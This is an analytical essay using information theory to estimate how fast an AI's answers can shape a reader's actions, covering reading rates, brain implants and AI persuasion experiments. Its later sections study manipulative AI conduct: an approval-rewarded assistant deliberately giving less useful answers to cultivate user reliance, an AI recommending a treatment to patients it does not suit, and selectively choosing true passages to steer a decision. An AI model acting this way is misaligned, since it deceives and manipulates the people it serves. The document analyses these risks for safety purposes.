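Suppose a woman asks an AI how to remove limescale from a kettle and spends a minute reading its 238-word answer, which carries about 1,200 bits. She then uses one of four descaling agents (2 bits), in one of eight amounts (3 bits), for one of eight soaking times (3 bits), and rinses the kettle between one and four times (2 bits). If all the options were equally likely beforehand, her actions contain 10 bits, or about one bit for every six seconds of reading. The other 1,190 bits went into the wording, the explanation of why acid dissolves limescale, and perhaps a warning she already knew. If the AI had given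 the same instructions in completely different words, she would have treated the kettle the same way.

Some of the remaining bits may affect her later, for instance when a neighbour asks about his coffee machine, but only if she remembers them, and memorising is slow too. The record holders in the memory contests, who had trained for the task and were doing nothing else, stored between 4.9 and 17.7 bits per second. Ordinary readers surely don't retain 20 bits of exact wording from every second of reading. They keep the gist, which can be enough to act on but contains far fewer bits.

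The reading rate is an upper limit on how fast a text can inform a reader's actions, and most reading informs them far more slowly. Tasks come close to the limit when nearly every word matters, as in reading aloud, taking dictation or typing in a program from a printout.

### Spoken answers

Many AI systems can also speak their answers. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) analysed recordings in 17 languages and arrived at about 39 bits per second, the most widely quoted rate for speech. As Zheng and Meister explain, this rate is the speed of speech multiplied by the density of information in it, and as one rises, the other tends to fall. Fast speech tends to consist of common words that carry little information, and speakers slow down for words that are unexpected in context.

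The figure of 39 bits per second for speech is too high because it includes much of the redundancy of language. At the 160 words per minute recommended for narrated presentations, it would mean almost 3 bits per character, and even at 240 words per minute it would mean about 2. Shannon's experiments with written English gave 0.6 to 1.3 for a person who had read the preceding text. Most of the difference between 39 and Zheng and Meister's 13 bits per second for listening therefore comes from how the bits are counted. People probably get information more slowly from a spoken answer than from a written one, because they read faster than anyone comfortably talks and cannot easily skip ahead while listening.

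### Speed reading, expertise and displays

At 700 words per minute, a speed reader gets through almost 60 characters per second. But Zheng and Meister note that comprehension suffers at this pace, so the true rate, after allowing for errors, is considerably below 60 bits per second. They don't say how far below, and it may depend on what the reader wants. Someone who needs to know which of four treatments an AI recommends may get more useful bits per second by skimming, because one sentence contains the recommendation and the reader can skip most of the rest. Skimming doesn't help someone reading a contract in which every clause matters.

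An expert reads familiar material faster, but she can also predict more of it, so each character gives her less information and her rate in bits may hardly change. However, she can do more with each bit. Jiang observes that a short sentence can convey rich content when both sides share a language, a history and a situation, because the words only have to point to what the listener already knows. Xie and Alanwar cite an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly described abstract figures to each other. One description began as a long phrase about someone skating with both arms stretched forward and shrank to "the ice skater". Similarly, a cardiologist who reads the name of a standard treatment can carry out a long series of steps that aren't in the text. Most of the information in those steps comes from her training, and the text only selects among routines she already has.

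Charts and pictures use the eye's parallel processing, which prose barely uses. With eight lines on a graph, a reader can see almost at once which one ends highest, whereas finding the largest of eight numbers in a paragraph takes several seconds. Both yield the same 3 bits, so the graph is several times faster. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore claims that displays can carry far more than prose. But the relevant rate measures the information a person extracts from a picture, not the storage the picture takes up. Zheng and Meister mention an image-recognition program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and so extracts 10 bits from an image of 1.2 million bits. A person who glances at a photograph and names the main object also selects about 10 bits. The high rates for object recognition, 30 to 50 bits per second, come from exposures of half a second, and no one has shown that people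 can keep this up for minutes. Good graphics can plausibly bring a reader closer to the top of the human range, but there is no evidence for rates well above it. Showing several answers side by side wouldn't help either, since people can attend to only one at a time.

### Brain implants

Elon Musk thinks the body limits how fast people can communicate with AI. In a 2018 interview, he said his company Neuralink aimed to build a fast connection to the brain so that people could live in symbiosis with AI. He said "you just can't communicate through your fingers" because it is too slow.

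Zheng and Meister call the belief behind this the "Musk illusion". Because a person could think or do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, it feels as though they were all going on at once, although they happen one after another. Zheng and Meister predict that even through an implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, and they suggest that he use a telephone instead. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist thanked in their acknowledgements, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around the speed limit on conscious thought.

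Jiang notes that their prediction goes beyond their data. All the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings remains possible, and only experiments can settle how fast it is. Jiang still expects diminishing returns, because more electrodes let an implant record more brain activity but don't necessarily give a person more to say. Software may detect a word in someone's brain activity because she wants to say it, or because she is silently reading, imagining or suppressing it. An implant that transmitted all of these words would send more bits, but they would include words she didn't mean to say. She has to select and confirm the words she means, which takes attention. For people with paralysis, the early gains can still be very large, because an implant bypasses damaged nerves and muscles.

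So far, implants are slower than fingers. Zheng and Meister list one that decodes attempted handwriting at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and another that decodes attempted speech at up to 62 words per minute, or about 5 bits per second, half the rate of their typist. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (2025) describes a person with paralysis who used an implant to move virtual fingers to targets. They reached 143 targets per minute when the system decoded two kinds of finger movement and 81 when it decoded four. Devices that need no surgery do worse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026), people achieved 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with an ordinary mouse and less than half a bit per second with Brainfingers, a brain–computer interface for pointing at a screen.

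Paradromics (2026) reports a much higher rate in its own benchmark, more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The company's planned clinical study was still waiting for regulatory approval. The benchmark measures how quickly and accurately the device and its software can tell signals apart, so it is not evidence that a person could communicate at that rate. Angle explains the difference with a speed camera, which needs a high-resolution image to make out a number plate only a few characters long. An implant may likewise need to record enormous amounts of brain activity to recover a few bits of intention reliably.

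Musk's complaint about fingers concerns what people send to machines, whereas an AI's answer goes from the machine to the person. Implants that feed information into the brain have a poor record. According to Zheng and Meister, after decades of work, everyone who has received a retinal implant to restore sight is still legally blind, and the main companies behind these devices have closed. Zheng and Meister recommend having a computer describe the scene in words instead. Angle agrees that this is currently more useful than an implant that produces 100 flashes of light, but he objects that people who have lost their sight want to see again, and a description doesn't let them do that.

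Jiang thinks that stimulating the brain could speed up learning, but doubts that anyone could copy a pianist's skill into another person, because the skill depends on the pianist's own hands, muscles and years of correcting errors. He leaves open whether implants could one day write facts or concepts directly into the brain. Nobody has yet demonstrated an implant that delivers the content of a text faster than reading does.

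### A working range

A reasonable working range for a person reading an AI's answer is 10 to 40 bits per second. The lower end is the rate at which people select deliberate actions, as in typing. The upper end is near the top of the estimates for fast reading and matches Zimmermann's older maximum for conscious processing. The table shows how the rate depends on the reader's speed and the text's predictability, using Shannon's two bounds and the round figure between them.

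| Speed | 0.6 bits per character | 1 bit per character | 1.3 bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 words per minute (narration) | 8 | 13 | 17 |
| 238 words per minute (average reading) | 12 | 20 | 26 |
| 336 words per minute (slower eye-movement estimate) | 17 | 28 | 36 |
| 540 words per minute (faster eye-movement estimate) | 27 | 45 | 59 |

Ten of the twelve values are between 8 and 36 bits per second. Only someone who reads at 540 words per minute exceeds 40, and hardly anyone reads unfamiliar advice that fast with full understanding. Pierce and Karlin's readers reached 40 to 50 bits per second when they read random words aloud, so 40 is not an absolute ceiling, but saying a word takes much less thought than deciding what to do about it.

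The range could also be too high. Readers slow down for difficult material, they often know part of an answer already, and an AI's prose may be easier to predict than the texts used to produce these figures. Time spent weighing an answer also counts as attention but brings in no new text, so a person who reads for one minute and thinks for another halves her average rate.

A minute of continuous reading, at 10 to 40 bits per second, amounts to 600 to 2,400 bits. This is a generous estimate of how much reaches her actions, as the ten bits for the kettle show. Measuring this directly would require an experiment in which many people ask the same question, receive answers that vary at random, and then act. One could then calculate the mutual information between the answers and the actions per second of reading. The existing figures come from typists, gamers, memory champions and studies of reading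 speed.

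## Does the reader's rate or the length of the text limit the AI's influence?

Either can limit the AI's influence. A text cannot guide a reader's actions by more bits than it contains, or by more bits than she can take in during the time she spends on it, so the smaller of these two amounts is the limit. The argument rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality.

### From the text to the world

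Let *M* be the message that the AI writes, *R* everything the reader then does that might depend on it, and *W* the later state of the part of the world we care about. If the message can affect the world only through the reader, the three form a chain:

$$M \to R \to W$$

The arrows stand for a precise condition, the Markov condition: for anyone who knows what the reader did, learning the message as well does nothing to improve their prediction of *W*. The inequality then follows:

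$$I(M;W) \le I(M;R)$$

The state of the world cannot carry more information about the message than the reader's actions carried. Suppose the patient with four treatments always follows the AI's recommendation, so her choice carries 2 bits about the text, but her pharmacy supplies one generic drug for the first two treatments and another for the other two. The tablets she takes home carry only 1 bit, and nobody can tell from them which of two treatments the AI recommended. Later steps can preserve or lose information, but they can't restore it. The same holds when the output of one noisy channel feeds into another, an example from Venkataramanan's *Channel Coding Converse* (2015).

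The proof takes two lines, and Yao Xie's lecture notes *Data-processing, Fano* set it out. One can count the information that *R* and *W* jointly give about *M* in either order:

$$I(M;R,W) = I(M;R) + I(M;W\mid R) = I(M;W) + I(M;R\mid W)$$

The Markov condition makes I(M;W | R) zero, so I(M;R) exceeds I(M;W) by exactly I(M;R | W), which cannot be negative. This difference is the information about the message that is present in the reader's actions but not in the state of the world.

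The chain describes influence only if nothing else connects the message with the world. For instance, an AI's weather forecast shares information with the weather but has no effect on it.

### The two ceilings

The text sets one upper limit on I(M;R), which can't exceed the entropy of the message, H(M). This is because I(M;R) equals H(M) − H(M | R), and the remaining uncertainty, H(M | R), can't be negative.

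The reader sets the other. **Attention time**, *T*, is the number of seconds she spends on the AI's output. If *C* is human throughput, at most *C* × *T* bits can pass from the text to her actions. This product is the **reader's limit**. Together,

$$I(M;W) \le I(M;R) \le \min\big(H(M),\; C\,T\big)$$

A reader may act weeks after closing the document, so there are two stages: reading the text and acting on what she remembers. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, analyses a similar chain from people to an AI, in which people's values shape their judgements, and their judgements shape the feedback that developers use to train a model. Each stage has a capacity, and the data-processing inequality implies that the smaller capacity limits the whole chain. If a reader has weeks to act but only minutes to read, the reading stage has the smaller capacity. Using the same *C* for both stages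 is a simplification, though Zheng and Meister found that the rates of perception and movement were about equal in the tasks they reviewed.

Cao adds that the true limit may be lower than the smaller capacity, because the conditions that get the most through one stage may not suit the other. For example, a string of random words might fill a reader's memory at the highest possible rate but give her nothing to act on.

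Fano's inequality, which Yao Xie derives in the same notes, converts a shortage of bits into a chance of failure. Suppose a reader has one minute to copy a random 301-digit number, which contains about 1,000 bits. At ten bits per second she gets 600 of them on average. If *P* is the probability that her copy contains a mistake, then

$$P \ge \frac{1000 - 600 - 1}{1000} \approx 0.4$$

so she fails at least 40 percent of the time. That minimum allows for someone who gets the whole number on some attempts and very little of it on others. Someone who gets exactly 600 bits every time would almost never produce a correct copy. An AI that can influence the world only through her faces the same odds if its goal requires 1,000 exact bits and she gives it a minute.

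### A short answer and a long report

A 100-word answer in ordinary English contains 500 bits, at five characters per word and one bit per character. A reader who studies it for ten minutes at ten bits per second could take in 6,000 bits, twelve times as many as the text contains, so the length of the text is the limit. She can spend the extra time rereading, checking and thinking, which may well change her decision, but the additional information comes from her own knowledge.

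A 50,000-word report contains 250,000 bits by the same count. If the reader spends an hour on it, her limit is 36,000 bits at *C* = 10 and 72,000 at *C* = 20, or 14 and 29 percent of the report, so her rate limits the AI's influence and the report's length does not. Doubling the length would not raise either limit, although the longer report might contain more useful passages for her to find.

The two ceilings are equal when *C* × *T* = *H(M)*, which gives the crossover time:

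$$T^{*} = \frac{H(M)}{C}$$

If she attends for less time than this, the reader's limit applies, and if she attends for longer, the text's does.

| Text | Bits | Crossover at 10 bits/s | At 20 bits/s | At 40 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 500 | 50 seconds | 25 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 1,000 words | 5,000 | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 10,000 words | 50,000 | 1 hour 23 minutes | 42 minutes | 21 minutes |
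| 50,000 words | 250,000 | 6 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 28 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |

Neuroscientists disagree about *C*, but this hardly affects which limit applies in the two examples. The text would be the limit after an hour with the long report only if *C* exceeded 69 bits per second, which is higher than any entry in Zheng and Meister's table. *C* would have to be below one bit per second for the reader to be the limit after ten minutes with the short answer.

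In the column for 20 bits per second, the crossover time is the time it takes to read the text once. That rate is an average reading speed multiplied by one bit per character, and H(M) is the number of characters multiplied by the same one bit, so the bits per character cancel. At 238 words per minute, reading 50,000 words takes three and a half hours. If *C* is the reader's own reading rate, that rate is the limit when she skims the text or doesn't finish it, and the text's length is the limit when she reads it more than once. At *C* = 10, the rate for deliberate actions, she would need to spend twice as long on a text before its length became the limit.

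### How many bits a text can hold

Five bits per word is on the high side for a long document. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) gives Shannon's estimate for English as 0.6 to 1.0 bits per letter, or 3 to 5 bits per word, which puts the long report at 150,000 to 250,000 bits. Most of Scheibner and colleagues' estimates were still falling at the longest context they tested, and the report, at 250,000 characters, is twenty-five times longer. They also consider a simple picture in which all the words of a document share a hidden property, roughly its topic, and a reader who had identified it would face less than half a bit of uncertainty per character. At exactly half a bit, the report would contain 125,000 bits and the crossover at *C* = 10 would come after three and a half hours instead of seven, so the reader's rate would still be the limit in an hour's reading.

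The 500-bit figure for a short text could be too low, because it assumes ordinary prose. An AI could exceed it by writing lists, part numbers or odd turns of phrase. Entropy is highest when all the possible messages are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number, as Sudan and Kim (2006) show in *Lecture 3*. A hundred words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,024 contain 1,000 bits, and 500 characters drawn at random from 26 letters and a space contain almost 2,400. A guaranteed ceiling on the information in a text therefore requires counting the possible texts rather than assuming typical English.

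The same rule can make the ceiling very low. Armstrong and O'Rorke describe a "low-bandwidth Oracle" that can only select from a list of outputs that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. If the list has 1,024 entries, each answer carries at most 10 bits, even if every entry is a thousand words long. In this case, the number of texts the AI could have sent limits its influence, regardless of their length.

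### The daily ceiling

A 16-hour waking day has 57,600 seconds. At ten bits per second, someone who spent every one of them on AI output could take in at most

$$16 \times 3600\ \text{s} \times 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}} = 576{,}000\ \text{bits}$$

which is 72 kilobytes, or the content of about 115,000 words of ordinary English. The ceiling is about 1.2 million bits at *C* = 20 and 2.3 million at *C* = 40.

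Zheng and Meister do the same multiplication for a lifetime to estimate the most a brain could learn from experience. A person who absorbed ten bits per second day and night for 100 years would collect about 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. They point out that this would fit on a thumb drive, even with the person's genome added.

### What the ceiling assumes

The data-processing inequality is a theorem, but applying it to advice requires four premises about people and their circumstances:

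- The reader is the only path from the text to the world.
- The rate *C* is a true capacity, and not merely the performance that researchers have happened to observe.
- Attention time is fixed, or at least known.
- Influence that the reader doesn't notice is also slow.

### Other paths

An identity in Bun (2019), in *Introduction to Information Complexity*, makes it possible to calculate what happens when the reader is not the only path. With the letters used here, it reads

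$$I(M;W) = I(M;R) + I(M;W\mid R) - I(M;R\mid W)$$

The middle term was zero in the chain. If the message can also affect the world other than through the reader, this term measures what the message reveals about the world beyond what the reader's actions reveal, and the total can exceed the reader's share by at most that amount. Suppose the patient's sister also receives the AI's answer, and her own choices carry 50 bits about it. The ceiling is still 2 bits for the patient's choice, but it is 52 bits for the family. A program that executes the text without anyone reading it can add far more, since no human rate applies to it.

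The choice of *R* also matters. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) stresses that the inequality is a theorem about random variables with a specified joint distribution, so anyone who uses it has to define those variables. If *R* records only which treatment the patient chose, then her phone call to her sister is a second path. If *R* includes the phone call, her diet and her choice of words, the chain holds, but *C* must then cover all of these actions. The published rates count only actions that matter for a task. This mismatch weakens the argument, although most of what the rates leave out, such as balance and posture, doesn't depend on the text.

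Conversation complicates the chain in another way, because the reader's replies shape the next message. If she says she has chosen the second treatment and the AI congratulates her, the transcript and her choice share 2 bits, but the influence ran from her to the AI. A variant called directed information accounts for this by counting, at each turn, only how much the messages so far improve a prediction of her next action, given her earlier actions. Her rate limits this quantity too. But in a conversation an AI can find out what she already knows and skip it, so a larger share of the limit may go to information she will use.

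### Capacity and observed performance

*C* × *T* is a ceiling only if *C* is the most that any text could convey to a reader per second. Experiments show only how well people did with particular material, so each result is a lower bound on capacity. Pierce and Karlin got readers to 40 bits per second and more simply by using a large vocabulary, and an AI might discover formats that work better still. Cao defines capacity for a given source of inputs, not for the best possible source, and notes that its value changes with the source. Likewise, the figure of ten bits per second holds for typing, cubes and cards, but nobody has shown that it holds for every text an AI could write.

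Indirect evidence suggests that the true capacity isn't vastly higher. Competitors in memory contests have good reason to look for better ways of encoding what they see. Zheng and Meister report that competitors typically imagine a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and place each item along the route, which turns digits or cards into the kind of material the brain handles well. Even with that technique, the records stay below 20 bits per second. An AI that searched millions of formats might improve on this, but a hundredfold improvement would be very surprising after seventy years of experiments and competitions.

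Setting *C* at the top of the observed range is sensible for a safety argument. At 50 bits per second, an hour allows 180,000 bits, five times as many as at 10 bits per second, and the reader's rate still limits the influence of the long report. Such a ceiling also works better for hours than for seconds, since people may briefly exceed a rate they can't sustain.

### Attention time

The reader's limit is easy to calculate for a past conversation because its duration, *T*, is known. For a future conversation, *T* depends partly on the AI. If an assistant is so engaging that a reader uses it for two hours a day instead of ten minutes, her limit rises from 6,000 to 72,000 bits a day, even though her rate stays the same.

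Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a closely related process. His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later follows it turn by turn and could not find the route alone. The model tracks ε, the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, which changes from round to round:

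$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades with disuse, and η measures how strongly a message builds reliance. Flattering messages, for instance, have a high η. The factor 1 − ε accounts for reliance having less room to grow once the person follows most of the advice.

In each round, the AI can either give its most helpful answer or "cultivate" by sending a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. It is rewarded according to the user's approval, and users who rely on it approve more. In Oberman's worked example, reliance doesn't fade, and cultivating lowers approval by 0.1 units in the current round. If the user starts with no reliance, cultivating once raises reliance, ε, to 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Each round counts for 5 percent less than the one before. In a session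 of 15 rounds, the extra approval adds up to 0.097 units, less than the 0.1 lost, so the best policy is always to give the most helpful answer. In a session of 16 rounds, it adds up to 0.102 units, so cultivating in the first round increases the total reward. If the session never ended, the formulas imply that the best policy would be to cultivate for 64 rounds, until the person followed the advice about 47 percent of the time, and then give helpful answers.

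These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't come from observing users. Oberman's ε also measures how often people comply, not how long they read. But a system rewarded for every minute of use has the same incentive. It gains from being less useful today if that brings the reader back tomorrow, provided the relationship lasts long enough to make up for the loss.

An AI's influence also grows when people follow its advice more often, even if they spend no more time reading it. The choice of the patient who follows the AI half the time carries about 0.45 bits of information about its recommendation, while the choice of the patient who always follows it carries 2 bits. Both may have read for a minute. The reader's limit is 600 bits in either case, although the AI's actual influence is more than four times as large for the second patient.

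Oberman concludes that checking the level of influence once, when a system is deployed, cannot guarantee much about later losses of control, because the interaction itself changes that level. An outside cap that the interaction cannot raise does limit how much control the person can lose from then on. A timer that ends each day's session would similarly cap attention time, *T*. Without a timer, the only firm value for *T* is the length of the waking day, and the only firm ceiling is the daily one.

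### Influence outside awareness

I(M;R) includes influence that the reader doesn't notice, so awareness matters only for the value of *C*. If text could influence people unconsciously at a further 100 bits per second, *C* would have to include that rate.

There is good reason to think that reading speed limits even the unconscious influence of written text, because words can't affect a reader whose eyes never reach them. At an average reading speed, the words she sees carry about 20 bits per second, including any information that affects her unconsciously. Layout and emphasis add only a little, since a heading or a word in bold distinguishes only a few possibilities. The length of the text also sets a limit. Even a reader who absorbed everything instantly could get no more than 500 bits from an ordinary 100-word answer.

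This reasoning is weaker for synthetic voices and video, because tone, timing and facial expression carry information beyond the words, and people take it in at a very high rate. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this information affects people's decisions, so the premise, though plausible for text, is largely untested for other media.

### What the bits count

A ceiling of *n* bits means that an AI can reliably select one of at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> outcomes. It doesn't measure how complicated or important the chosen outcome is. Suppose a hospital has a 20,000-word evacuation plan that its staff have rehearsed, and the manager asks an AI whether the smell of smoke justifies using it. The answer is "yes" or "no", so it carries at most 1 bit. If it is "yes", hundreds of people spend the next hour carrying out steps that would take about 100,000 bits to write down, none of which came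 from the AI.

Lappin and Bell observe that in Shannon's system, meaning is present before anyone transmits anything. A single bit can have a larger effect when the reader has prepared more. Zheng and Meister rely on the same effect when they propose that a paralysed person could control a robotic exoskeleton with commands such as "Siri: sip beer". Three words are enough if the machine can already find the glass and bring it to the person's mouth.

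Readers can also work out consequences that the text doesn't state. A mathematician who reads "try induction on the number of edges" may write a ten-page proof, while a beginner may get nowhere with the same hint. The proof contains no more information about the hint than the hint itself did, so the inequality holds, but the mathematician might not have found the proof without the hint. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* argues that two learning systems can likewise obey the same information limit and still differ greatly in what they can discover from the same data.

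The number of bits also doesn't measure the stakes. A wrong turn on the way to the supermarket and a wrong turn onto a closed mountain road each take one bit to select. Oberman calculates that if an adviser can redirect 5 percent of the probability at each step, and the person's effective horizon is ten steps, the person could lose as much as half of everything they stood to gain. This worst case requires the redirected steps to be the ones that matter most.

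## How much can an AI steer one reader within the limit?

An AI can steer a reader a long way within the limit if a few decisions matter most, because naming one option takes very little information even when there are an enormous number of them. It can't steer the reader far if its plan depends on giving new instructions rapidly.

| What the message picks out | Possibilities | Bits | Seconds at 10 bits/s |
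|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to sign a contract | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One day in the next hundred years | about 36,500 | 15 | 1.5 |
| One living person | about 8 billion | 33 | 3.3 |
| One square metre of the Earth's surface | about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 49 | 4.9 |
| A random 20-character password (64 symbols) | 2<sup>120</sup> | 120 | 12 |

A message that identifies a person, a day and a square metre needs 97 bits, which would take a minimum of about ten seconds to read. Ordinary English is less compact, so reading it would take longer, but a sentence or two would still be enough.

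Small pieces of advice can also have a large effect when they come regularly. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so naming one of them takes about 5 bits. A beginner who copied a strong chess program's moves through a 40-move game would take in only about 200 bits over several hours, and could beat a grandmaster.

The limit matters when new choices come faster than a person can pass them on. Suppose an AI coordinates 200 drones searching for a lost hiker, and each drone needs one of eight headings every second. That takes 600 bits per second. If someone reads the headings and enters them by hand at ten bits per second, only one heading in 60 gets through. At 40 bits per second, one in 15 does. The AI could send a broader instruction, such as "search the northern slope first", but then the drones or their operators would have to work out the headings themselves.

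The limit delays some other tasks without preventing them. For example, a person could copy out a 10,000-bit computer program in about 17 minutes.

A few bits are enough to name an action, but the reader also has to be willing to take it. An experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested one-bit advice. Participants looked at 12 faces and judged whether they were more sad or more happy overall. They then saw an AI's answer, also "more sad" or "more happy", and could change their own. They changed it on 32.7 percent of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3 percent of those where it agreed.

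If the AI disagreed half the time, its verdict carried 1 bit, and people's decisions to switch or stay carried about 0.18 bits of information about that verdict. Some of those 0.18 bits may reflect the faces rather than the AI's influence, because the AI probably disagreed more often about ambiguous faces, where people were less sure of their first answer. Still, one bit of unexplained advice apparently changed many answers.

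### Choosing what the reader sees

In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), the economist Herbert Simon argued that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He reasoned that information uses up its recipients' attention, so they bear most of its cost. He suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. He added that an information system relieves people's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) includes long extracts from Simon's paper.

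An AI assistant that reads a thousand passages and shows its user ten meets Simon's condition. It also gains influence, because the user's decision now depends on which ten it shows. Suppose each passage is 238 words long and the user has ten minutes, enough to read exactly ten at an average pace. There are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> ways to pick ten passages from a thousand, so the AI's selection contains up to 78 bits. The passages themselves contain about 12,000 bits. Other people wrote all ten, and every word may be true. If each of four treatments has some favourable trials, the AI can make any of them look best without inventing anything.

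The reader's slowness makes this possible. At 238 words per minute, she would need almost 17 hours to read all thousand passages. If she could read them in ten minutes, it would hardly matter which ones the AI put first. She can ask for evidence on the other side or sample the passages the AI left out, but this also takes attention. Editors and search engines have influence for the same reason.

A selective adviser can even mislead people who reason perfectly and know exactly how it selects. Suppose a treatment suits 30 patients in every 100, and an AI can tell from their records which ones. Patients take the treatment only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that it suits them. If the AI reports honestly, 30 patients take it. But an AI meant to promote the treatment could recommend it to those 30 and to another 30 whom it doesn't suit. Half of these recommendations are right, so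 each patient who receives one still has enough reason to follow it, and 60 patients take the treatment.

Before any advice, a patient's uncertainty about whether the treatment suits her is 0.88 bits. The honest report removes all of it, while the manipulative recommendation removes 0.28 bits on average. Because the manipulative recommendation conveys less information about the patient, a narrow channel doesn't automatically favour honest advice.

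Economists call this kind of problem Bayesian persuasion. Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, studied it for a persuader whose channel is noisy and allows only a limited number of messages. They proved that the persuader's gain has an upper bound that depends on the channel's capacity. A persuader who combines many independent problems of the same kind can get arbitrarily close to that bound. Capacity limits persuasion, but in the example the persuader needs only a fraction of a bit per patient, and a reader can take in ten bits every second.

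### Facts and opinions

Experiments on real readers have mostly measured changes of opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models, and then rated the position again. Across 707 issues, the models argued for positions the researchers had assigned. The effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

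The researchers also randomly assigned the models different strategies. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy. Appealing to the reader's moral values was less effective than the basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

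Strategies that produced more factual claims also tended to persuade more. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. But the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, so some other feature of fact-filled replies may have contributed.

Conversation also worked better than a single 200-word message, by 41 percent for one model and 52 percent for another. At an average pace, 200 words take 50 seconds to read, so people spent about ten times as long on the conversations. The advantage may therefore come from the dialogue, the extra attention time, or both.

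*Artificial Influence*, a general analysis of persuasion by AI published in 2023, suggested that an AI could write many candidate replies and send the most persuasive one, much as a politician might choose among drafts from a team of speechwriters. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this two years later as part of their study. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn.

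Picking one reply out of 12 raised the effect by 2.3 points for two openly available models. Each pick takes at most 3.6 bits, or about 25 over a seven-turn conversation, so a very small amount of selection made a measurable difference. The gain was only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial models, possibly because their candidate replies were more alike. The chosen replies also tended to contain more claims, so part of the gain may have come from the amount of information.

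### Writing faster than a debater

If information persuades, an AI's speed should give it an advantage over people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, reported in the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. The readers did not know whether they were writing to a person or an AI.

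The AI persuaded people more than the debaters did. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In another condition, the researchers slowed the AI and shortened its messages to match the debaters.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI (percentage points) |
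|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI, and readers felt they learned less from it. The unrestricted AI's advantage therefore seems to depend on how much it can write in the time available. But the restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

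The reader's limit helps to explain this result. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation of six or seven turns, which would take about eight minutes to read. The restricted AI wrote about 350 words, which take a minute and a half. The median persuasive conversation in these studies lasted 14 minutes. A reader who faced a debater spent much of that time waiting, so the length of the text limited what she could take in. The unrestricted AI's text contained about 9,500 bits, close to the 8,400 bits a reader could take in over 14 minutes at ten bits per second.

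If this is right, the AI has already gained most of what it can from writing speed. Replies of 3,000 words would go mostly unread unless the reader gave them more time. Returns were diminishing within the experiment, since three times as many claims moved opinions about 14 points instead of about 10. At the earlier study's rate of 0.30 points per claim, the 25 additional claims would have added 7.5 points, but they added only about four. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

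Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, the number of claims might make the case look strong, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular reader. If the third reason is right, most of what she reads has no effect on her opinion, and the AI needs many claims only because it can't tell in advance which argument will work.

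Reading speed also limits how well people can resist persuasion. Simon observed that we listen patiently to people who talk faster than we do because we can't process information fast enough to refute them. We find the hole in their argument the next day. His father's rule was "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." In the 2026 experiments, readers could hardly tell which persuaders were unreliable. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the reader's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up was only 0.05. Checking 37 claims takes far longer than reading them, and a reader can't check them while reading takes all her attention.

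### Donations and lasting effects

In a further experiment, people talked with an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people in a control conversation, those who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more, and those who had talked with a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. A gift in whole pence has 101 possible sizes, so the choice contains at most 6.7 bits of information. A reader can take in far more than that in about ten minutes, the length of the conversations. The stakes were very low, though, since people were giving from a pound they had just received, and the result may not hold for larger sums.

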